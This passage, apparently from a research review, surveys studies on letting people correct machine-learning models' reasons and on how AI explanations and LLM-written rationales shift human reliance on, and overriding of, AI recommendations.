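The first part is the usual penalty for wrong or unsure answers, and the last part is a common way to discourage extreme weights. The middle part contains the reviewer's corrections. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if feature $d$ changed slightly. Multiplying by $A_{nd}$ keeps this sensitivity only for marked features. If nobody marks anything, every $A_{nd}$ is zero and training proceeds as usual.

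In a two-class model that passes a weighted sum of features through a logistic function, the derivative for a marked feature with weight w is w(1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. If w is 2 and p is 0.9, the squared penalty is 2.56. Cutting w to 1 while keeping p the same lowers it to 0.64. The model can keep p the same by shifting weight to unmarked features, which is what the reviewer wants. It can also reduce the penalty by moving p towards 0.5, which makes all its predictions less confident. A very large $\lambda_1$ is therefore harmful, and Ross and colleagues found that it reduces a model to guessing.

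Researchers normally choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by testing several values on held-out examples. This fails here because held-out leaves from the same laboratory lie on the same gel, so a model that uses the gel as a shortcut still scores well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until $\lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}}$ is roughly as large as $L_{\text{answers}}$. In their tests, missing this target by a factor of ten made little difference.

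They chose to shrink the influence of irrelevant features instead of enlarging that of relevant ones, because in a clear-cut case a small change in even a relevant feature should barely affect the answer. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since a person's marks may be imprecise.

Unlike CAIPI, this method needs both features that mean something to the reviewer and a model whose output has a usable derivative. Individual pixels rarely mean much to a reviewer, so Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to a late layer of the network, which represents larger shapes and is also the source of the heat maps that a reviewer would see.

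### Results with simulated reviewers

Most tests of these methods involve no reviewer. A program that already knows which features are irrelevant supplies the corrections.

Ross and colleagues added a small grey patch to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The shade of the patch encoded the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without patches.

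Teso and Kersting did the same with pictures of clothing. The uncorrected network scored 48% on the test. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%, about the same as the 85% reached with Ross and colleagues' penalty. Both methods can therefore remove a known shortcut, but these gains are close to a best case, because the researchers planted the shortcut, built a test on which it fails and corrected every training picture without error. At six seconds a picture, a person would need 100 hours to correct all 60,000.

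Far fewer corrections may be enough. In the coloured-grid task, Ross and colleagues needed marks on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to switch the network to the other rule, but only 50 when they included some marked examples in every training batch. Marks can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. The network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples when everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, compared with almost 10,000 when it had labels alone. But marking only the corners as irrelevant, which pushes the network towards the top-row rule, made it less accurate until it had more data, perhaps because that rule is harder to learn.

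Ross and colleagues also tried to avoid the need for a reviewer to do the marking. They trained a series of models, penalising each for using the features that earlier models had relied on most. An expert could then inspect the models and choose the one with the best reasons. On the digits with grey patches, the second model in the series matched the accuracy of a network trained on clean pictures.

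Corrections can also fail because the model cannot learn from them. Teso and Kersting tried CAIPI on the coloured grids with two kinds of support vector machine. Corrections had little effect on the kind that spreads its weight over many features, but they clearly steered the kind that relies on a few features towards whichever rule the simulated reviewer preferred.

#### "Ignore this" or "look at that"

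A reviewer could mark what the model should ignore or what it should use. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared the two on clothing pictures with planted patches, again with perfect simulated marks. The score was the overlap between the model's heat maps and the item of clothing, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Without feedback, the average score was 0.27. Marking the clothing as relevant raised it to 0.44, and marking the patch as irrelevant raised it to 0.65.

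Both kinds of feedback slightly reduced the accuracy of the labels, from 87.7% to 85.2% when the marks showed the clothing and to 85.5% when they showed the patch. Hagos and colleagues consider this loss acceptable in exchange for better explanations. But their network seems to have relied little on the patches to begin with. Even without feedback, its heat maps overlapped with the patches by only 0.05, and it scored far higher than Teso and Kersting's uncorrected network. The experiment therefore supports "ignore this" as the better way to redirect a model's attention, but it does not show that doing so makes this model more useful.

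Satriani and colleagues found a similar result with 1,830 real photographs and no planted patches. They tested CAIPI, the right-reasons loss and the two combined in 22 settings, using outlines of the people in the photographs as simulated feedback. The model's heat maps overlapped more with the person in 18 settings. Its accuracy rose above the original 74.6% in only two settings, by less than one percentage point. In the worst setting, it fell to 62.9%. One version of CAIPI raised the overlap from 0.32 to 0.50 but lowered accuracy by more than eight percentage points.

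Some of that loss may come from giving up shortcuts that also work on the test photographs, and some from damage done by the altered pictures or the penalty. The experiment cannot separate these causes because it had no test photographs in which the shortcuts fail. The outlines also included people's clothes, so the feedback could reduce the model's use of a kitchen or a surfboard as a clue to gender, but not its use of a skirt.

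#### Correcting the leaf classifier

Schramowski and colleagues tried to make this separation with their leaf images. A plant biologist examined the network's explanations and decided that the background is always a wrong reason. The researchers applied this rule to every image as a mask and retrained the networks with their version of the right-reasons loss. The judgement came from a real expert, but nobody corrected explanations one by one.

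On the original images, accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. The researchers had no photographs of leaves without the misleading gel, so they replaced the background of the test images. When they filled it with the average colour of the background, the uncorrected network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When they used the average colour of whole images instead, the uncorrected network fell to 50%, no better than guessing between two classes, and the corrected one scored 82%. The corrected network also relied on the spots that the disease causes, which the original had made essentially no use of.

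Losing four points on the original images therefore seems a small loss in exchange for a model that can still diagnose leaves when the gel is no longer a useful clue. This result is stronger evidence than a better-looking heat map, but the test was designed around the one fault the researchers had corrected, and it does not show how the network would perform on leaves in a field.

The same correction worked less well for a network trained on ordinary colour photographs. The researchers tried several settings but could not make the network ignore the background completely. They explain that the useful signs of disease lie mostly outside the colours a photograph records, so this network had less useful information to learn from. Even when a reviewer is right that a model is using a bad reason, the data may not contain a good enough replacement.

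### Seventeen students watch a model learn

Teso and Kersting's paper also includes a questionnaire answered by 17 undergraduates. The students watched a simulated model learn to recognise three-by-three black-and-white images whose top two corners are white. They made no corrections themselves, so the questionnaire does not test corrections by real people.

Each student saw three sessions of five rounds, with the same images and predictions in every session. The model was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The first session had no explanations. In the second, the highlighted pixels settled on the two top corners by round four, and in the third they never did. The table shows how many students answered yes to each question.

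| Session | Does it now classify correctly? | Has it learned the correct rule? | Would you like to test it on ten more images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 65% | 35% | 82% |
| Explanations reach the right rule | 76% | 65% | 71% |
| Explanations stay wrong | 29% | 12% | 41% |

The students clearly noticed bad reasons, which a reviewer must do before correcting them. But the task was tiny, and the researchers had told the students the right rule, so wrong highlights were easy to recognise. Schramowski and colleagues later ran a larger version with 106 people in three separate groups. They too found that people lost trust in a model with wrong explanations even when its predictions were right. Their participants also gave no corrections.

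### When real users retrain the model

The EluciDebug experiment by Kulesza and colleagues let people change a working classifier and measured the result. Its 77 participants had little or no programming experience. They started with a classifier trained on only five hockey and five baseball messages, and had another 1,185 unlabelled messages. They had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. The control group could only label messages, while the other group also had explanations and word controls.

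The word controls are a third way to update a model. EluciDebug used a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely each word is to appear in messages on each topic. The estimate is

probability of a word = (p + F) / (sum of p for all words + sum of F for all words)

where F is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages on that topic, and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. When a user dragged a word's bar upwards, the program increased p. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 90 times in total in the hockey messages, and "goalie" occurs once. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (10 + 90), or 2%. If the user raises its p to 9, the probability becomes (9 + 1) / (18 + 90), or about 9%. The program rescaled p as users labelled more messages, so that new data did not gradually drown out the user's advice.

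The table gives the main results. F1 measures classification quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and misses lower it.

| Measure | Labels only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 gain per action, selected words | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1, selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
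| F1 gain per action, all words | 0.65% | 0.97% |
| Final F1, all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Understanding was 52% higher in the group with explanations, and each of its corrections improved the classifier about twice as much as corrections from the group without them. It reported no greater workload. These results are the most direct evidence here for letting people correct a model's reasons, because real people produced a better classifier in the same 30 minutes.

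But the advantage depended on the kind of classifier. In the experiment, the control group's classifier used only the ten most informative words. When Kulesza and colleagues later recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the control group's classifier did better because the group had labelled almost four times as many messages. Correcting words is the better choice for a user with few messages and little time, but labelling messages may work better when labels are quick and plentiful.

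The understanding score also needs caution. Participants read three short training messages and then explained how the classifier would sort 12 others. For this test, those who had used the full program also received a display of important words like the one they had worked with. Most of their lead came from words with no obvious link to the topic (6.8 points out of 8, against 2.8). The display would reveal these words, so the higher score may reflect access to it rather than a better understanding of the classifier. Neither group grasped that the number of messages in each folder also affected predictions, although the program explained this with a bar chart.

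The group with explanations also had the word controls, but the recalculation with all words gives a hint about the separate effects of the two, because it used only people's labels and ignored their edits to words. In that recalculation, the group still did at least as well as the control group after the same number of actions. Seeing the classifier's reasons may have helped people choose more useful messages to label, but having the word controls may equally have changed which messages they chose.

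In an earlier experiment, everyone had the same controls. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people an internet radio program that they could adjust by rating songs, describing what was wrong with them or setting rules such as "never play songs from the 1980s". Half the participants also had a 15-minute lesson on how the program chose music. Those participants understood the program better than the others, and still did after using it for five days, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the music it played.

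People whose understanding improved most over the five days did find their efforts more worthwhile, but improvement explained only 7% of the variation in those ratings, and the researchers had not assigned it at random. The program's small music library may also have limited everyone's satisfaction. Still, the result gives some reason to think that much of EluciDebug's benefit came from the controls. The lesson came before the music rather than with each recommendation, so the result is weaker evidence about explanations attached to individual proposals.

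### How good are people's corrections?

Unlike simulated reviewers, people make mistakes. In the labelling experiment by Ghai and colleagues, nearly half of the comments on the model's explanations were too vague to use. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 713 participants that measured errors more exactly. They tested whether the order in which people see good and bad explanations biases their corrections. Nourani and colleagues had earlier found that people who saw an AI do well at first came to rely on it too much, but those participants could not correct the system.

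Pesenti and colleagues showed people blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had detected a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct in every group. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed level for a third. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the classifier had learned from their feedback in between.

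The order of the examples made little difference. On average, people's boxes covered 75% or 76% of the true face area in all three groups of the first experiment, and 78% in all three groups of the second. The clearest effect was on difficult photographs with a wrong box, where people who saw most of the errors early kept slightly less of the wrong box (19% overlap) than those who saw most of them late (24%). Designers of such systems probably don't need to worry much about the order in which examples happen to appear.

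The accuracy of the corrections is a greater concern. When the classifier's box was wrong, people's final boxes covered only 69% of the face on average in both experiments. Explanatory interactive learning is meant for these cases. People also made correct explanations worse, reducing a correct box's coverage of the face from 100% to 67% on difficult photographs in the first experiment. The heavy blur and the time limit made the task harder than many real ones, so these figures should not be taken as typical of reviewers in general.

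Pesenti and colleagues trained no model on the corrections, so they could not measure how such errors affect later predictions. A misplaced box would mark part of the face as irrelevant, and the right-reasons loss would penalise the model for using that part. CAIPI would instead produce copies of the image with that part changed and the label kept the same. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the altered copies less weight when reviewers are not experts. This limits the harm from bad corrections but also weakens good ones, unless the system can tell them apart.

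## Accepting or overriding a recommendation with and without reasons

When nobody retrains the model, an explanation can improve results only by changing the reviewer's decision on that case. In the earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, people did better with an AI and its explanations than without help, but the AI alone would have done even better.

Such gains may come from people deferring more to an AI that is better than they are, or from catching more of its errors. When the AI is much better, reviewers also have little to contribute, because they may get the same few cases wrong.

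### An AI no better than its reviewers

To separate these possibilities, Bansal and colleagues picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so copying its answers would gain almost nothing. Each of the 1,626 crowd workers either judged whether 50 beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, did the same with 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

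Each condition had about 100 people. One group had no help, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either words that LIME had identified as influential or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. For the LSAT, a researcher shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the right answers to at most two sentences, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style. Wrong recommendations therefore came with arguments as polished as those for right ones.

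Some displays gave reasons only for the recommended answer, and others also gave reasons for the runner-up. An "adaptive" display gave reasons for the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and they earned money for right answers. On the reviews, they received an extra 50 cents for scoring above 90% and a dollar for scoring above 95%, scores that nobody could reach by always following the AI.

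People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. These human-AI teams also did better than either people or the AI alone on the other two tasks. Compared with people alone, their accuracy was 20% higher in relative terms on the LSAT but only 2% higher on the book reviews.

Adding explanations did not detectably improve accuracy further. People who also saw reasons for the recommended answer judged 88% of the beer reviews correctly. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group with confidence scores on the beer reviews (p = 0.24), the book reviews (p = 0.22) or the LSAT (p = 0.64). People who saw reasons for both answers did no better than those who saw reasons for one. Replacing LIME's highlights with the researcher's in the adaptive display made no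 significant difference on the reviews, so the crudeness of automatic highlights probably doesn't explain why explanations didn't help.

### Gains on right advice, losses on wrong advice

When the recommendation was right, people who saw reasons for it were more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. When it was wrong, they were less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT. These gains and losses largely cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues had not listed this pattern among their hypotheses for the main experiment, but they had seen it in a pilot with 150 people judging beer reviews.

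The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people with explanations were about 5% more accurate than the confidence group. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the AI's errors on these reviews without help, and so learned to rely on it less. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of those judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. One person stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. But the researchers also write that the AI's errors overlapped more with people's own errors on book reviews than on the other tasks, which would make them harder to recognise, so the reason for the exception is unclear.

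The adaptive display shows how hard it is to correct overreliance by making people doubt the AI. The AI made eight errors on each set of 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often when they saw a counter-argument on those reviews, but the AI was still right on 18 of the 25. If the counter-argument led people to reject an extra 10% of these 25 recommendations, right and wrong alike, each person would on average correct 0.7 errors and introduce 1.8 new ones. To benefit from doubt, people also need to work out which of the doubtful recommendations are wrong, and Bansal and colleagues found no sign that the counter-arguments helped enough with that.

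Few people used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Among participants who said they had used the highlights, 27% on the beer reviews and 32% on the book reviews said they used them to read faster. Only 17% said they used them for checking, and this fell to 2% on the LSAT, where checking took more effort. One participant who did check wrote that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times" and became more cautious about its advice. Of those whose comments the researchers analysed, 13% said they followed the AI when they couldn't decide.

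The experiment measured only accuracy, so it would have missed any time saved. It also showed people the recommendation before they had formed their own view, which may have encouraged anchoring. Its participants were crowd workers doing everyday tasks. An experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, also from 2021, compared explanations with a prediction alone, without a confidence score, and still found that the explanations did not improve accuracy.

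### Written rationales of varying strength

These older explanations were mostly highlighted words or short notes. A language model can write a fluent case for any recommendation and make it more or less forceful on request. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations make a difference. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues.

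In one experiment, 320 people judged either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Each participant saw a table of facts about the person, such as education or weekly study time, and a prediction by OpenAI's model GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw a rationale by GPT-4o, which was instructed to explain neutrally for one group, persuasively for another and extremely persuasively for the third. Each of the four groups had 80 people, half on each task.

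The rationales appeared gradually, as in a chatbot, to discourage participants from skipping them. After six practice cases, each participant judged 20 people and learned the right answer after each one. GPT-4o was right on roughly 67% to 69% of a larger set of student cases and 72% to 76% of the income cases, so participants had many errors to catch.

Before the experiment, Marusich and colleagues registered the hypothesis that more persuasive rationales would increase reliance on the AI (the share of cases in which people followed its prediction) and reduce accuracy. Reliance differed significantly between the four conditions (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = 0.03), but accuracy did not (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = 0.44). F compares variation between conditions with variation among people in the same condition, and a larger value is harder to explain by chance.

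In follow-up comparisons, people who saw neutral rationales followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only predictions (p = 0.03). Persuasive rationales had a similar but weaker effect that was not significant (p < 0.09), and reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, so the differences did not follow the predicted order. The extreme versions' exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. How well people's confidence matched their accuracy did not differ substantially between conditions.

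In exploratory analyses, Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People in every condition followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but those who saw rationales were worse at telling the two apart. Rationales increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. These increases could still have changed overall accuracy slightly. For example, if rationales raised acceptance of both kinds of prediction by five percentage points, then with an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). With 80 people per condition and 20 answers each, the experiment could easily have missed a change that small, but its results make a large gain or loss in accuracy unlikely.

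Response times, another exploratory measure, were much longer with the extremely persuasive rationales. Timing began only once the whole text was on the screen, so the wait for the words to appear does not explain the difference. People may have spent the extra time rereading or trying to decide whether to believe the text, but they were not significantly more accurate.

About 30% of people who saw only predictions scored higher than the AI, as did 31% of those who saw neutral rationales, 22.5% of those who saw persuasive rationales and 23.8% of those who saw extremely persuasive ones. These differences were not significant, and they give no reason to think that more persuasive rationales help people outperform the AI.

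In a medical experiment, the effect of explanations depended more clearly on whether the AI was right. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that primary care physicians and people without clinical training looked at images of skin with an AI's help. When a language model explained the AI's diagnosis, the lay participants became more accurate if the AI was right and less accurate if it was wrong.

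### Screening ideas for MIT Solve

Unlike incomes and exam results, many decisions at work have no right answer that researchers can look up, and reviewers may have little to test a rationale against. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied such decisions with MIT Solve, a platform that runs competitions for social projects with up to $1 million in funding. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 real submissions to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The researchers counted 72 of the evaluators, who were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers, as experts. The other 156 came from the wider community.

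The evaluators decided whether each submission was good enough to reach the next stage. Some criteria were objective, meaning evaluators could settle them from facts, and others called for opinion. The experiment had three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass or fail the submission, and the same recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these conditions.

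GPT-4's rationales gave plausible reasons for its recommendations, but they did not describe the model's internal workings. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 produces both the recommendation and the rationale through the same process of predicting text. The recommendation may still be right when an evaluator finds a flaw in the rationale. Evaluators can also learn little from a sound rationale about how GPT-4 arrived at its recommendation.

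#### Two versions of the result

Across 3,002 decisions, adding rationales made evaluators follow the AI's recommendations more often but did not improve the quality of their decisions. The later accounts all agree on this, but they differ on whether evaluators with rationales did better than evaluators with no AI. The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that both AI conditions outperformed unaided screening. The newest version reports this benefit only for recommendations without rationales. Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported the newer conclusion in September, and the abstract for a November seminar at TECHNIS, a research group on innovation, repeats it.

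Both versions use the same evaluators and submissions, so the difference presumably comes from how the researchers scored or analysed the decisions. The newer conclusion should take precedence, but it is not settled. Finding a significant gain with bare recommendations but not with rationales also does not prove that the two conditions differ. The evidence on particular kinds of error is more informative.

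The researchers counted an evaluator's decision as correct if it matched the decision of independent experts. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a business summary of the research, says there were four experts. A "wrong" rejection is therefore one that the experts disagreed with. Nobody knows whether the project would have succeeded, and experts can also misjudge an unusual idea.

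#### Good ideas rejected

The rationales had their strongest effect when GPT-4 recommended rejection. According to the abstract at TECHNIS, evaluators followed this advice disproportionately often, so they rejected substantially more submissions that the experts would have advanced. They also wrongly advanced fewer weak submissions, according to Okoone. But a weak idea that advances at this stage faces another round of evaluation, whereas a rejected good idea may never get a second look. A particular concern in the 2025 version was unconventional ideas with high potential.

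This problem would not have been visible in the overall agreement rate. Okoone reports that unaided evaluators agreed with GPT-4 on 54% of decisions, compared with about 75% in both AI conditions. The abstract of the 2025 working paper, reposted by Ethical Psychology, gives a similar increase of 19 percentage points with AI assistance. If the two AI conditions had similar agreement rates, the extra compliance from rationales must have been concentrated in some kinds of recommendation.

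In an early analysis by Lane and colleagues, evaluators followed GPT-4's recommendations to reject a submission on subjective grounds 12 percentage points more often when they saw a rationale. There was no significant difference for objective criteria. One possible reason is that evaluators can look up whether a submission meets a factual requirement, but not whether an idea is original enough. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

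#### Did rationales replace checking?

The newest version attributes the lack of improvement to fewer "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly rejects wrong advice. According to the abstract at TECHNIS, rationales suppressed these overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

The results for bare recommendations give this account some support. Those recommendations improved decisions, so GPT-4's advice must have been useful on balance. If rationales had led evaluators to accept a little more of all its advice, good and bad, quality should have risen further. It did not, which is consistent with evaluators no longer making worthwhile overrides. But GPT-4's advice to reject may also have been less reliable than its advice to pass. Evaluators who followed more of its rejections would then make more mistakes, even if they checked as carefully as before.

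Mouse activity provides more direct, though limited, evidence of whether evaluators checked GPT-4's recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more while examining the recommendation were more likely to override it, particularly if they were given a rationale. Lane and colleagues interpret the clicks as a sign of greater scrutiny. But evaluators who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find grounds for overruling it, so the correlation does not show that scrutiny caused the overrides. Even so, some evaluators looked further when they were given a rationale.

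In an interview for Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux said that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically than non-experts did, but usually ended up agreeing with the AI. Because of this extra scrutiny, the AI did not speed up their work. Agreement after scrutiny is worth more than agreement without it, although both look the same in a record of decisions.

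### Does persuasion cause overreliance?

These researchers think the problem is persuasion, because a well-written argument makes a wrong recommendation look right. The experiments above cannot easily test this, because people saw a recommendation and a rationale together. *Arguments that Alter Minds* describes an experiment with arguments but no recommendations. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, and selected the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each answer. For example, it argued that a bedroom is a good place to listen to the radio because it is private, and also argued against the bedroom because people often share one.

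People rated how plausible each answer was on a scale from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). They saw the argument for the answer, the argument against it, or both. The table shows how their average ratings differed from those of other people who saw no argument.

| Argument shown | Right answers, social questions | Wrong answers, social questions | Right answers, general questions | Wrong answers, general questions |
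|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| For and against | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible, as the persuasion account predicts, but made right answers seem less plausible. The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers shrank from nearly two points to about one, so a rationale can make the two harder to tell apart. *Arguments that Alter Minds* offers a possible explanation: in ordinary conversation, when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", listeners may infer that it is only plausible.

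Arguments against an answer had larger effects than arguments for one. They lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a point, whereas arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by less than half a point. Similarly, rationales in the MIT Solve study were most influential when GPT-4 advised rejection. The similarity is only suggestive, because people in this experiment rated single answers rather than accepting or rejecting them. The ratings without arguments also came from an earlier study, so differences between the raters may account for some of the changes. Those differences cannot explain the large gap between ratings given with arguments for and against, because the researchers collected both sets in the same way.

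One-sided arguments had a similar effect in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). The paper measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This can differ greatly from overreliance, the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Suppose an AI gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and a reviewer accepts 63 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Overreliance is 18 out of 30, or 60%, but false trust is 18 out of 81, or 22%.

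In that experiment, people judged more answers to be correct when they saw a language model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. False trust was very high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when people saw both the merits and the demerits of the answer. This is more encouraging for two-sided explanations than the review and LSAT experiments, where reasons for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy. However, a lower false-trust rate does not guarantee more accurate decisions, because a reviewer can also lower it by accepting only the safest answers and rejecting many right ones.

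#### Shortcuts instead of arguments

A rival account holds that people often don't weigh the argument. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) explains overreliance with dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions quickly, using mental shortcuts, and only some through slow analysis. On this view, the mere presence of an explanation could make an AI seem competent. If people over-rely on an AI because its arguments are too convincing, designers could tone them down, but if people barely read the arguments, designers would have to get them to think about the case.

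The results with GPT-4o's rationales fit the second account better. Neutral rationales raised reliance significantly, but more forceful ones did not raise it further. This could mean that having any rationale matters more than how persuasive it is, though the exaggerated wording of the extreme version may also have cancelled its advantage. Lane and colleagues, the MIT Solve researchers, combine the two ideas. In their 2025 version, they found that evaluators complied more when the rationales were persuasive and consistent across criteria, and they suggest that people treat a coherent story as a shortcut for judging whether advice is sound.

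Another research team has already retreated from the persuasion account. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts that Cohen, Kraus and colleagues first called their results a "persuasion paradox", but retitled the paper in August 2026 and removed the word "persuasion" from its text. In their experiment with visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's rationale recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's estimated probability of being right. But each condition had only 20 people, and the differences in error recovery across the conditions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

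On LSAT questions, the same researchers found the opposite. People who saw a language model's rationale answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the recommendation and 60% for the AI alone. They also recovered from more of the AI's errors than any other group. Fluent writing therefore doesn't always persuade people to accept wrong answers. A likely reason is that readers can check a claim about an LSAT passage against the passage itself.

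The strength of newer models may also matter. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote the rationales in the MIT Solve and prediction experiments, and language models have since become much more capable. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the humans, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

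That advantage may not carry over to short rationales. Hackenburg and colleagues traced it mainly to the speed with which AI systems supply large amounts of information. Coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length. A rationale of a few sentences leaves little room for large amounts of information. Marusich and colleagues also compared their rationales with texts from newer models and did not expect substantially different results, though they have not repeated the experiment with people.

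#### Reasons that lead people to override

People respond to the content of explanations, and some reasons make them less likely to accept an AI's recommendation. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which explanations highlighted either gender or information relevant to the task. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

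This is evidence that people pay attention to reasons and act on them, but also that attention alone does not ensure better decisions. An employer might want reviewers to reject recommendations that depend on gender, even correct ones, for the sake of fairness. But according to De-Arteaga, the explanations did not make decisions fairer either.

People's incentives also affect whether they want to see the reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have earned the most profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when the explanations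 were purely financial or did not reveal demographic information, which suggests they preferred not to know about the bias.

In another of Chan's experiments, people also undervalued explanations that complemented information only they had, even though using the explanations made their decisions more accurate.

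## When an explanation helps a reviewer catch an error

Explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, right or wrong. In some experiments, though, people who saw explanations caught more errors than people who saw only the proposals. Researchers have attributed the difference to how easily people can check the answer, which explanations the system shows, what reviewers learn as they work, and how expert they are.

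### Answers that are easier to check than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reviewer verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the reviewer must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the reviewer can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes much less effort than finding a path.

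Most explanations don't work like this. A chart may show that a loan applicant's income counted heavily towards a model's refusal, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. Fok and Weld describe two ways even an attentive reviewer can go wrong. An AI may have a believable reason for a wrong answer, so the reviewer doesn't notice the error. It may also have a bad reason for a right answer, and the reviewer may then reject the answer. A reviewer who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

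They conclude that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation faithfully describes how the model works. A justification that the AI made up afterwards would do, as long as the reviewer could check it.

If a reviewer can always tell whether the AI is right, accepts its right answers and solves the remaining cases alone, then

team accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

where p is the AI's accuracy and h is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises one reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. If both the AI and the reviewer were right 80% of the time, the team would reach 96%.

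Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They credit explanations with complementary performance (the team doing better than either the person or the AI alone) in only five. All five involved tasks with answers that people could check, such as trivia questions and mazes. In three other results, teams with explanations also achieved complementary performance, but so did teams that saw only recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern fits the theory that explanations help when they let people check the AI's answer, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. Experiments that deliberately vary how easy an explanation is to check are better evidence.

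### Tracing a path through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran such experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one. The researchers set the AI to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

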